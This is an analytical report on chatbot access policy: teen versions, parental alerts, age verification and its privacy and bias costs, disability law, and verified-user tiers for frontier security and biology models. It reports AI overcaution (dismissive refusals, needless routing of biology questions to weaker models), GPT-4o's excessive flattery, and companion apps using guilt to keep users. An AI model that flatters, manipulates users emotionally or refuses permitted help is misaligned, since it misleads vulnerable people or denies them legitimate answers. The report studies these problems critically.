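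The rules about friendship and homework had less effect. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me", as it had before the launch. With Study Mode off, ChatGPT usually suggested turning the mode on, but it completed all 80 homework assignments.

### Whether parents get the alerts

To test the alerts, the Institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers posed as four teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, and wrote explicitly about the crisis for periods ranging from under five minutes to an hour. None of these parent accounts received an alert. The Institute did receive four alerts for two older accounts that testers had used for weeks. Two came within an hour, one after three hours and one after three days.

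OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and it added this to its help page. This weakens the result, because the Institute found that it had linked some of the accounts less than three hours beforehand. But others had been linked for longer, and they produced no alerts either. The Institute doesn't say how many accounts were in each group, so the test can't show how often alerts fail for a family that linked its accounts a month ago. The Institute suspects that alerts depend on weeks of worrying conversations rather than on how serious one conversation is, which is plausible, though four alerts are weak evidence for it.

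Some of the missing alerts may not have been failures. One of the invented teenagers, 14-year-old Amara, lived with an abusive father. Alerting him could have endangered a real girl in her position, and a counsellor or another relative would have been a safer contact. OpenAI could let teenagers name such a person, as it already lets adults do through Trusted Contact.

The Institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s and wants OpenAI to exclude them until independent tests show that the protections work. Its results do not establish that exclusion would be better, because it compared two versions of ChatGPT for teenage accounts and did not compare teenagers who had ChatGPT with teenagers who had no chatbot. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two versions. A reply that leaves out the hotline is worse for a depressed boy than one that includes it, but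 if OpenAI excludes him he gets no reply at all, and he may not tell anyone else.

The Institute's concern about false reassurance is more persuasive. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says parents will take the launch to mean the chatbot will alert them if their child is in trouble. A parent who believes that may ask fewer questions, so unreliable alerts could be worse than no alerts.

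A restricted version can also be too cautious. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child-safety experts judge chatbots, notes that a reply can avoid all prohibited content and still be dismissive or unhelpful to a young person in trouble. A company that measured only how often its chatbot refused would count such replies as successes.

### Making the ordinary chatbot safer

Some protections can apply to everyone, so the company doesn't need to know who the user is. A chatbot can flatter people less, never claim to be human, and respond well to anyone who mentions suicide. California's law lets companies apply such protections to everyone instead of checking ages.

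In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the chatbot excessively agreeable. The withdrawal protected teenagers who had lied about their age, people entering manic episodes and people who wanted an honest opinion of a business plan, without OpenAI having to identify any of them. Age rules don't protect the adults among them. When Character.AI announced its ban, people immediately asked about harms beyond those to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

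A universal rule could remove some features of companion apps with almost no loss to users. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps and found that 37.4% of the apps' responses used emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt. Probably few, if any, adults benefit from this, so a ban need not be limited to minors.

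Such a rule would have to cover small companies as well as large ones. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* recommends shared safety standards because teenagers find the services with the weakest protections when protections vary. Enforcing these standards would still be difficult because one person can build a companion site in three weeks, and some users already teach one another to make chatbots with no safeguards.

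### The cost to adults who want franker help

*Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"* reports that many adults complained of being treated like children when OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to a stricter model. Some adults have good reasons to want plainer answers. A nurse may need to know what dose of a drug is lethal, and a widow may want to talk about her husband's suicide without being shown a helpline each time. A universal safeguard makes the answers worse for both of them in order to make them safer for other users.

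Defenders of universal safeguards can reply that users could change the default. The nurse could read a short warning and turn on franker medical answers without proving her qualifications. Many people never change their settings, so the safer default would still protect those who had not thought about the matter.

But the people who change a default may be the ones who most need it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers access to it again. Some of these users may have found the older model better for their work, but others had lost something like a friend. A safer default does little to protect lonely people who are determined to switch it off.

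A company could delay changes to some settings. Franker medical answers could start at once, while a 3 a.m. request for a more affectionate chatbot could take effect the next day. A few protections, such as the rule against encouraging suicide, could stay fixed. Sexual roleplay would still need an age check.

### What would show that exclusion is better

No published study appears to have compared similar teenagers who had no chatbot, a restricted chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot with good safeguards for everyone. Researchers would need to record the teenagers' sleep, loneliness, schoolwork and self-harm for at least several months, along with any other chatbots they used. Exclusion would be better if the teenagers without a chatbot fared best, even counting those who moved to another app.

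*SAFE-Teen* (2026) tests part of it well, using 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. In about half of the conversations, an added prompt told the chatbot that the user was 13 to 17 and that it should avoid romantic roleplay and emotional dependence and encourage the user to seek support from other people. All other settings stayed the same, so the design isolates the effect of the prompt far better than a comparison of July with September. But the teenagers were simulated too, so the study can't show whether the prompt affects real teenagers' sleep or friendships, or leads them to switch to another app.

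Researchers could run a trial with real teenagers. In a 2020 study, Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks and found that they became slightly happier. A similar trial with chatbots could measure loneliness and sleep, but probably not the rarest and worst harms. If one in 1,000 teenagers using a restricted version came to serious harm in a year, and exclusion halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

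Existing bans cover enough people for researchers to study their effects. Character.AI's ban ends at 18, so researchers with access to the right records could compare users just before and just after their eighteenth birthdays, as Carpenter and Dobkin did for drinking at 21. If hospital visits for self-harm rose once users regained access to the chats, but not among 18-year-olds who had never used the app, that would be good evidence for the ban.

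Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and will close the platform if it can't find a suitable buyer, according to its statement *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Its adult users would then lose their companions too, and researchers could study where those users went and how they fared.

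## Privacy, exclusion and discrimination

Even a check that protected the right people would burden everyone else. Premise 5 of the argument for restricting people is that these burdens are proportionate. Every user who takes a check gives up some personal data. The other burdens fall on people who can't complete a check, people whom the software often misjudges, and people who have little else to turn to if they lose access to a chatbot.

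### What companies collect and what has leaked

When ChatGPT mistakes adults for teenagers, they can verify their age through Persona, which deletes their images within seven days. OpenAI lets users cover the number on an identity document, but their name, face and date of birth must be visible. Adults who verify their age to escape age prediction avoid the data collection it involves, but verification collects other personal data.

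Deleting images after seven days limits how many a thief can take at once. A company that checked 1,000 people a day would hold images of about 7,000 people at any time. Without deletion, it would hold images of 365,000 after a year. But deletion gives much less protection against someone who keeps access for months. Over five months, a thief could copy each day's images before the company deleted them, and collect images of about 160,000 people.

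Hackers had access to IDScan, an American company that checks identity documents for businesses such as car rental firms and cannabis shops, from April 1 to September 2, 2026, according to *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026). KrebsOnSecurity (2026), which broke the story, found a criminal website that claimed to be selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. IDScan estimated that 13 to 15 million people were affected, and *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) reports a later filing that lists 13 million. IDScan has not explained its estimate and says it has not seen all the stolen data, so the true number could be much higher.

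A smaller breach in 2025 is more relevant to chatbots. Hackers stole photographs of identity documents from a customer support contractor for Discord, a messaging platform. Discord counted about 70,000 affected users, while the hackers claimed to have more than two million photographs, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. The contractor had used the photographs to review age-related appeals, according to a Discord statement quoted by PC Gamer. Some victims were therefore probably adults who had appealed because Discord had wrongly restricted them. Discord later tested Persona, which could keep the data for up to seven days, according to Fortune (2026).

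These breaches show that checks can leak documents, but not how likely any one check is to do so, because nobody counts the companies that keep documents safe.

### Why a chat log is more sensitive than a shop visit

IDScan's customers kept copies of the driving licences they scanned, whereas a cashier who only glances at a licence forgets the name within minutes. The stolen files recorded the date and time of each scan, so they could reveal that someone visited a cannabis shop in Las Vegas on a particular afternoon. They could also help a violent former partner find someone, because they link a face to a name and often an address.

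A chat log can reveal much more. The bereaved lawyer's log might contain months of late-night conversations about her marriage, her drinking and her doubts about a client. She could get a new licence if thieves stole her licence number, but she couldn't make leaked conversations private again. A verified name would also make it hard for her to deny that the conversations were hers.

Many users would lose little privacy through an identity check. Someone who pays for ChatGPT by card, for example, has already given the company a name. People who use a free account under an invented name would lose more, and they may have chosen that name because they have something to hide from a husband, a parent or an employer.

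OpenAI's arrangement with Persona reduces this risk by keeping documents and conversations with separate companies. But Persona has to tell OpenAI which account has passed, so the two must be linked, at least for a while. TechRadar reported soon after the launch that OpenAI would receive only a yes or a no, but OpenAI says it now receives a date of birth or an estimated age. A date of birth reveals much more than a yes or a no, and OpenAI needs to know only that the lawyer is over 18. The computer scientist Philippe Golle estimated in 2006 that a date of birth, a sex and a postcode together could single out about 63% of Americans.

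A court order can also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted. Users could not prevent this, and the obligation lasted until September 2025.

### What private credentials would fix

*More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web in breach* (McConvey, 2026) argues that the IDScan breach strengthens the case for credentials that prove only that their owner is over 18. If a chatbot company never receives a scan, hackers can't steal one from it. The bank or government office that issues the credential would still hold identity data, but it usually holds that data already.

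Credentials do much less to protect the privacy of conversations. OpenAI can recognise a ChatGPT user who has logged in to an account, however good her credential is. The credential hides her name only if none of her email address, payment card and messages reveals it.

Once most people carry digital credentials, governments and companies may find other uses for them. Lueks and colleagues warn that a system built to prove age could also be made to prove nationality, gender or legal residence, and that no technical measure can confine it to age. They expect age limits to spread to more subjects, since some places already restrict information about reproductive health and gender identity in the name of protecting children. These are predictions, and a law that forbids companies to ask for anything except age could reduce the first risk.

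### Who lacks a document or a camera

Estimates of how many American adults lack identity documents differ widely. Lueks and colleagues cite a figure of 11% without a driving licence or similar photo identification. This figure may come from a 2006 survey by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, which found the same share. University of Maryland researchers found in a survey published in 2024 that about 9% of adult citizens had no current driving licence, but only about 1%, or 2.6 million people, had no government photo identification at all.

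A rule that accepted only driving licences would therefore exclude far more people than one that accepted any official document, and it would exclude some groups more than others. In the Maryland survey, 18% of black citizens had no licence, compared with 15% of Hispanic, 13% of Asian and 5% of white citizens. People with low incomes were also less likely to have one. Persona accepts passports, residence permits and work permits as well, which should help many migrants. But the Maryland survey covered only citizens, so it can't show how many migrants have none of these documents, or have one but are afraid to send it to an American company.

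Document checks are a particular problem for young adults. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of Americans aged 15 to 19 have no licence or similar identification. Most people in that age group are minors, whom an adult check is supposed to stop, but it also includes 18- and 19-year-olds, the adults most likely to fail a face scan and need a document.

Accepting expired documents would be an easy way to avoid some of this exclusion. According to its help page, OpenAI asks for a document that is still valid, but an expired passport proves a date of birth just as well as a current one. The change would make fraud slightly easier, since someone could, for example, use an older brother's expired passport, but comparing its photograph with a live selfie should catch many such attempts.

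Lack of a camera is a smaller obstacle. In a 2023 Pew survey, 90% of American adults had a smartphone, but only 76% of those aged 65 or over and 79% of those with household incomes below $30,000 did. A 2021 Pew survey found that 72% of disabled adults had one, compared with 88% of other adults. These figures overstate the problem for chatbots, because their users already have a device, often with a camera, though someone who uses ChatGPT on a library computer may not have a camera. OpenAI suggests that people who can't take a selfie use an identity document instead, but they have to upload a photograph of it, which usually requires a camera too.

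### Whose age the software gets wrong

NIST's tests can't settle whether facial age estimation is less accurate for darker skin, as people often say, because NIST does not measure skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues explain that the usual skin-tone scale was designed to predict sunburn, that nobody can apply it reliably to a photograph without knowing the lighting and the camera, and that software also responds to features such as cheekbones and eyelids. They instead compare people by region of birth, leaving out countries such as the United States and Britain, where many people's ancestors came from other continents.

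The differences between regions are large. The table shows how often four of the algorithms in NIST's August 2025 results judged 17-year-olds in photographs from immigration offices to be 25 or older.

| Algorithm | Girls born in West Africa | Girls born in Eastern Europe | Boys born in West Africa | Boys born in Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (first version) | 9% | 0.3% | 4% | 0% |
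| Cognitec | 9% | 0.6% | 4% | 0% |
| Czech Technical University (first version) | 34% | 4% | 27% | 3% |
| Dermalog (first version) | 7% | 31% | 9% | 4% |

Three of these algorithms misclassified girls born in West Africa as adults much more often than girls born in Eastern Europe, while Dermalog's did the reverse. The bias therefore depends on the product, and a company can reduce it by choosing carefully. The groups were small, so the 9% figures could be off by about three percentage points either way.

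All these errors mistake teenagers for adults, so the teenagers lose protection rather than access. Yoti's latest version in those results judged 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or older, compared with 0.8% of boys. If girls are also more likely to form a harmful attachment to a chatbot, which nobody has established, a face check would more often miss the teenagers at greater risk.

Age-estimation errors can wrongly restrict some groups more than others. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that an algorithm NIST added in May 2026, from the British company Onfido, wrongly rejected 12.8% of men and 6.0% of women. The newest algorithms in the same update had smaller gaps between groups. For example, the Slovak company Innovatrics cut its average error for East Africans to under 3.5 years.

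NIST has not measured how well the software works for disabled people. Its report card for the new Innovatrics algorithm (NIST, 2026) breaks errors down by age, sex and region of birth, but not by disability. Software could plausibly underestimate the age of an adult with a condition that affects growth or the shape of the face, but this is conjecture. NIST tests the software on stored photographs, not in live sessions, so its results do not show whether a blind woman can centre her face in the frame or a man with a tremor can hold the phone still.

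Even less is known about age inference. OpenAI's system might misclassify an adult with an intellectual disability as a child if they ask ChatGPT about cartoons and primary-school arithmetic at the same hours every weekday. It might do the same to an adult who is learning English from children's books. Liang and colleagues (2023) found that a related technology, programs for detecting AI-written text, wrongly flagged on average 61% of English essays by non-native speakers, whose vocabulary tended to be simpler. But OpenAI lists topics and hours of use among its signals, not vocabulary or spelling, so the comparison may not hold, and only OpenAI has the data to check.

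Ma and colleagues found in their review that researchers also rarely discuss who is responsible when a check wrongly excludes a young person, or what that person can do about it.

### Who loses most from a restriction

A restriction that deprives some users only of entertainment can deprive others of their only adviser. A 16-year-old who hasn't told his parents that he is gay may have nobody at home to ask about it. In surveys of LGBTQ young people by the Trevor Project, an American suicide-prevention charity that serves them, about four in ten called their home supportive of their identity, while about two-thirds said they had found support online. The charity recruits through social media, so its samples probably overrepresent people who like being online, but the gap is large.

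How much he would lose depends on the rule. A parental consent requirement could force him to explain why he wants a chatbot. ChatGPT's teenage version is less of a threat, because parents with linked accounts can't read his conversations. It still wouldn't help him if the company treated sexuality as a sensitive subject and the chatbot declined to discuss it.

People without a doctor are another group with few alternatives. About 27 million Americans had no health insurance in 2024, and many others have to wait weeks for an appointment. It's easy to exaggerate how much a chatbot helps them, since older models did not help people choose what to do when Bean and colleagues tested them in a trial. An age check would let these adults keep getting medical advice, even if it mistook them for teenagers, but a rule that excluded people with a history of depression would take that advice away from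 some of them.

Some disabled people use chatbots to do things others do unaided. Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, has used an OpenAI model since 2023 to describe photographs, so that a user can check the date on a carton of milk without calling a friend. Jang and colleagues (2024) had 11 autistic workers ask for advice on social situations at work, and the workers strongly preferred a chatbot to a person. But a coach who specialises in helping autistic job-seekers thought some of the chatbot's advice was questionable. People who depend on a chatbot may therefore lose the most if access is restricted and also be the most exposed to the chatbot's mistakes. Nobody appears to have measured how many people are in this position.

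### Refusing service because of mental illness

OpenAI and Anthropic don't exclude people because of a psychiatric diagnosis. But a company worried about lawsuits could decide to, and it could then refuse a man with schizophrenia who has been well for ten years.

In the United States, he would probably rely on the Americans with Disabilities Act, which forbids businesses open to the public to discriminate against disabled people. It covers illnesses that are in remission or controlled by medication. It can also cover people whom a business wrongly believes to be ill, so a company could not defend itself by showing that its detector was wrong. The Act lets a business turn away someone who is a direct threat to others, but this exception doesn't mention people who are a threat only to themselves.

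The company could argue that its rule was a safety requirement. Federal regulations allow such requirements if they are necessary and based on actual risks, not on stereotypes or generalisations. The Danish study of psychiatric records would be weak support, because it could not calculate the risk. Offering him a restricted version might not solve the problem either, since the Act generally entitles disabled people to the ordinary service even when a separate one exists.

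He might lose before a court reached any of this, because the Act applies to "places of public accommodation" and American courts disagree about whether an online-only business is one. In 2015 the federal appeals court for the western states, including California, decided that the Act did not cover Netflix and eBay, because their services had no connection to a physical place. The appeals court in Boston had taken a broader view in 1994. The same refusal might therefore violate the Act in Boston but not in San Francisco.

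California's own civil rights law, the Unruh Act, would help him there. It prohibits businesses of every kind from intentionally discriminating against people with mental disabilities. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a bankruptcy lawyer sue the online payment company Square under the Act over terms that excluded his profession, even though he had never opened an account. Openly excluding people with schizophrenia would be a much clearer case, and the Act provides for damages of at least $4,000 per violation.

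British law is clearer. The Equality Act 2010 applies to anyone who provides a service to the public, whether or not they have physical premises, though a foreign company might dispute whether the Act reaches it. Refusing the man because he has schizophrenia would be direct discrimination, which a company can't justify even if its motives are kind. If it refused him because of something caused by his illness, such as messages about hearing voices, it could defend itself by showing that the refusal was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. That would be difficult if referring him to a helpline or replying more carefully would have protected him equally well. The company must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers, which could include offering another way to prove their age if they can't take a selfie.

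These laws protect people better when their vulnerability comes from a diagnosis than when it comes from their circumstances. The British Act covers only impairments that have lasted, or are likely to last, at least a year, so the lawyer could not use it for three weeks of grief. Teenagers can't use it to challenge an age limit, because its ban on age discrimination in services protects only adults.

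### The defenders' case

Defenders of access rules can reply that leaving chatbots unrestricted is also unfair. Kempermann and colleagues found that the same advice was less safe for clients with debts, illnesses and few people to help them. A richer family may also have more time to supervise a teenager and more money for a therapist. In Pew's 2025 survey of teenagers, 14% of those in households earning less than $75,000 a year used Character.AI, compared with 7% in richer households. If companion chatbots like this are harmful, a rule that works would help poorer teenagers most.

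This is a good reason not to treat every unequal burden as decisive. But it supports a restriction only if the restriction works, and a poorer teenager who loses access to a chatbot may also have fewer alternatives.

Defenders can also say that a sensible design removes most of the exclusion. Suppose, to use invented percentages, that age inference wrongly flags 2% of a million adult users, or 20,000 people, and that a selfie clears 70% of those. The remaining 6,000 would need a document. At the rates in the Maryland survey, about 540 of them would have no current driving licence, and about 60 would have no photo identification of any kind. Demanding a document from everyone would exclude about 90,000 people if it had to be a driving licence, or 10,000 if any photo identification would do. Young adults are more likely both to be flagged and to lack documents, but even if that made the 540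 five times as high, fewer than 3,000 adults in a million would be excluded.

Such a design also protects privacy, because 980,000 of the million adults never send anyone a selfie or a document. The company could collect even less data by estimating age on the user's own phone, since the software doesn't need to store the photograph.

Lueks and colleagues point out that alternative checks can create tiers of users. A citizen with a modern identity card proves her age privately in seconds, a foreign visitor has to upload his passport, and a homeless man may have no way to prove his age. A company could have staff decide the remaining cases, perhaps based on a letter from a doctor or social worker, but this also requires the user to hand over personal information.

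These drawbacks seem proportionate when the check is required only for sexual roleplay, which most people can do without. If it were required for the whole chatbot, the few hundred people in every million who can't get through it would have a serious complaint. A ban on people with schizophrenia would be harder still to defend, because someone who has been well for ten years could not regain access with a selfie or passport.

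An appeal helps only people who use it. Some adults who disliked ChatGPT's age prediction said they would rather delete their accounts than send a selfie, which is understandable after the Discord breach. A company could find out whether its appeals work by checking how many wrongly restricted adults start one, how many give up, and whether those who give up are disproportionately poor, foreign or disabled. OpenAI's help page for age prediction includes none of these figures.

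## Verified-user tiers and access policy for frontier models

A verified-user tier gives people who prove their identity, profession or purpose a service with fewer restrictions than the ordinary version. Anthropic and OpenAI run such tiers for their frontier (most capable) models, mainly for work in computer security and biology. Adults who send Persona a selfie submit similar evidence, but usually to get the version of ChatGPT that other adults already have.

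### What applicants have to prove

A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help an engineer repair it or a criminal exploit it. Anthropic's generally available models therefore block most security work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anyone can use them to review code and fix known flaws, but professionals who need more access must apply to one of three tiers the company introduced in October.

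OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. It began in February as Trusted Access for Cyber. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026) describes how users verified themselves by sending Persona a photograph of a government identity document. The table lists the main requirements for each tier, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and an OpenAI help page.

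| Tier | Who can apply | What they must show | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, a description of their security work, secure sign-in | Defensive work, such as analysing malicious software |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also background checks and evidence of expertise, such as certified testers | Attacking systems with the owners' permission |
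| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfer systems |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | For individuals, identity, a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Stronger verification and access controls | Models trained for security work, including authorised attacks |

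The top access tier can allow users to do far more than the tiers below it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, and a specialised model available with Daybreak Red completed 95.0%. Individuals can currently apply only for Blue, so verification gives them almost no extra help with this kind of work.

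Biologists face similar conditions. In August, Anthropic's Fable models still blocked professional biology and drug development, and the company was setting up an access programme with the US government, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. Researchers can now apply for access through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's biology tier requires a verifiable identity, an organisational affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission, according to *Trusted access for biology research*.

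These requirements are meant to protect other people from the user. They don't measure the user's own risk of harm, so a severely depressed security tester could pass while a baker with good mental health and sound judgment would fail. A user's profession is also incomplete evidence of whether they will harm others. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic therefore also keeps data from nearly everyone in its security tiers so that it can check for misuse after approving them.

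### When officials chose the customers

For part of June 2026, the US government decided who could use some new models. President Trump had signed an executive order that let officials examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, if the developers agreed. The same month, his administration barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic took both models offline, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Americans therefore lost access too, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to verify every user's nationality.

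On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration. Officials also let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it was the version with more safeguards. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing company by company, without any law, process or oversight.

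The administration lifted the restrictions around July 1, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Officials may also have kept some control less openly. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) cites a mid-July CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the companies needed government approval for the organisations they admitted to their security programmes. The White House said participation was voluntary. By October the government had an acknowledged role in one tier, Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews every application with US officials.

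There is a reasonable case for involving the government. Its intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that a company doesn't, and a company that sells a model has an incentive to believe it is safe. But without published criteria, a hospital left off a list of 20 customers would have had no way to show that officials had made a mistake.

### Which features would also protect users

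The tiers' narrow scope is worth copying. They unlock particular kinds of work and leave the rest of the product unchanged. An age check could likewise apply only to sexual roleplay. An organisation that Anthropic considers unready for a higher tier gets any lower tier it qualifies for, and a refused applicant can reapply after seven days.

Daybreak's on-off switch would be useful too. In OpenAI's coding app, approved users get the ordinary safeguards until they turn Daybreak on. A nurse could likewise turn on franker medical answers at work and leave them off when she talks about her own life. The switch matters because being a nurse doesn't mean she is safe. Davis and colleagues (2021) found that female nurses in the United States were about twice as likely as other women to die by suicide in 2017 and 2018.

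Identity checks would protect users less than they would protect users' potential victims. Attackers have reason to fear giving their names, because the company can ban them and the police can arrest them. A man entering a manic episode who plans to invest all his savings has nothing to hide, and his valid passport would confirm that he is an adult without showing that his judgment is impaired.

Some features of these access policies could make vulnerable users less safe. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent some risky security and biology requests to an older model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. This makes sense when the user might get expert help with an attack. But Transluce found that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis, so sending a suicidal user to an older one could put him in more danger. A security tester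 can also accept having his conversations recorded as part of the job, while someone with suicidal thoughts may say less if he knows staff might read his messages.

Daybreak's appeals process would also be a poor model. OpenAI says that if an individual fails verification, support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. Some secrecy is defensible, because an attacker who knew exactly why he had failed might pass next time. A company that restricts an adult for his own good has much less reason to hide its reasoning from him. OpenAI also removed access from some individual Blue users because of its own technical error, then told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. Most of them could presumably manage without access for a while, but someone who relied on a chatbot for company might not.

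### Four policies a developer could adopt

A developer could require everyone to prove their identity before using the chatbot. It could instead give everyone the full chatbot and restrict a request or an account only when it detects a sign of danger. It could give everyone a safe version by default and unlock more for users who prove their age or profession. Or it could limit what the system can do for all users.

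Anthropic's Fable 5 passes biology requests it classifies as dual-use, such as some on toxicology, to a weaker model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that an update reduced these handovers by about 85% in the company's tests, mostly benefiting students, healthcare professionals and people with everyday health questions. Many of the earlier restrictions were therefore probably unnecessary, though the figure doesn't show how many dangerous requests now get through.

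Restriction by capability matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to use a feature that reviews riskier actions before the agent takes them and can block destructive ones. A developer could limit spending in a similar way, for example by letting an agent spend up to $500 a day and making it wait 48 hours before any larger payment. Some banks already use such delays. Monzo, a British bank, lets customers block gambling payments and makes them wait 48 hours after they ask to lift the block.

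The table shows how each policy would affect three users.

| Policy | 16-year-old studying chemistry | Adult in a manic episode with a payment-enabled agent | Nurse asking about lethal doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check for all | May have no suitable document; with one, gets a teenage version or no access | Passes, and the agent can spend his savings | Passes, but her passport doesn't show her profession |
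| Open access, restriction on detection | Gets help, though a question about a toxic gas may go to a weaker model | Protected only if his messages show signs of mania | Probably gets an answer, perhaps with a helpline banner |
| Safe default, unlocked by proof | Gets help with schoolwork but can't unlock adult features | Can prove his age and unlock payments | Gets a full answer once she proves her profession |
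| Restriction by capability | Gets full help, but an agent can't buy chemicals for her | Can lose only what the spending limit allows | Gets the same answer as anyone else |

The manic man benefits most from the limit on capability. If he has $60,000 in savings and his episode lasts a week, a limit of $500 a day reduces his possible loss through the agent to $3,500, as long as he cancels any larger payments or someone else notices them in time. The limit doesn't require anyone to diagnose him. Detection is less dependable, because he may not tell the agent how he feels, and a short instruction to buy shares looks the same whether he has slept well or hasn't slept for three nights. But the limit would also make someone buying a used car wait two days or make the payment without the agent, and the manic man could get around it by logging in to his bank.

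A verified-user tier could let a nurse get the fullest answer about morphine doses by proving her profession. The company could check her name against a public register of nurses, where one exists. But a man caring for his dying wife at home may also need to know how much morphine is too much, and he has no licence. If both can get the answer after a short warning, requiring proof of a profession delays her and makes the answer harder for him to get. It also does little to prevent suicide, since a nurse can be at risk of suicide too. Looking for signs of distress in the conversation is more relevant for both of them.

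Most of the policies work well enough for the 16-year-old as long as the company lets her use the chatbot for schoolwork. The exception is an identity check for all users. She may have no identity document, and if she has one, it shows only her age, which doesn't matter for a question about acids and bases. The check is also the least useful of the four policies for the manic man and the nurse. The best argument for it is that banned attackers would find it harder to open new accounts, but a company could get much of that benefit by checking only people who want dangerous capabilities.

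A developer can combine these policies. Spending limits suit actions that are hard to reverse, and detection suits conversations in which the danger depends on the user. Requiring proof suits the few features where a document can establish what matters, such as that a user is an adult before allowing sexual roleplay.

### Who decides and who is left out

Whoever approves access to these models can affect which businesses succeed. For example, a security firm with access may find flaws that its competitors can't. In April only about 40 organisations were due to get Anthropic's first Mythos model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. By early June Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments, and Axios reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for it.

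OpenAI presented its programme as an alternative to Anthropic's approach. One of its researchers told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But users still had to apply separately for OpenAI's best security tools, and Willison thought this was not very different from what Anthropic was doing. OpenAI has since said that it considers how much an applicant could strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. This is a sensible way to allocate a scarce tool, but it favours applicants who are already important.

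Clear rules reduce the danger of favouritism. Anthropic publishes detailed lists of the evidence it accepts, so applicants can roughly judge their chances before applying. The company still makes the final decision and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees violations of its policies. An outside body that heard appeals, as courts and tribunals do for many other licences, could make both officials and companies more accountable.

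Access also depends on size, money and location. Anthropic's programme is not available on its free plan, and OpenAI's is not available in every region. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access only if it has been in business for at least a year and has two certified testers. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that the company also considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic might therefore refuse a careful security team in an authoritarian country because of what that country's government could do. That may be a sound reason to refuse, but any hospitals the team protects would remain just as exposed to attack.

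People without access to a model can still benefit from it through others. Approved partners can use OpenAI's security models in their own products and services, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. Anthropic lets approved firms work for customers who see only the finished result. A small clinic could pay such a firm to check its systems. This arrangement is harder to apply to personal uses such as companionship, because a lonely person has to take part in the conversation to benefit from it.

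### Models that anyone can download

Restricted users can also use an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the numbers that determine how it works, so anyone with a suitable computer can run it without an account. They can ignore any rule about who may use it, and no company sees the conversations.

Attackers may already have had such an alternative in June. According to the news site DIGIT, Anthropic noted that other models, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities that researchers had found with Fable 5 before the ban. Kimi's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, usually lets people download its models. If Kimi K2.7 was generally as good as Fable 5 at this work, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers. But the two models could both find the same few flaws without being equally good at finding new ones.

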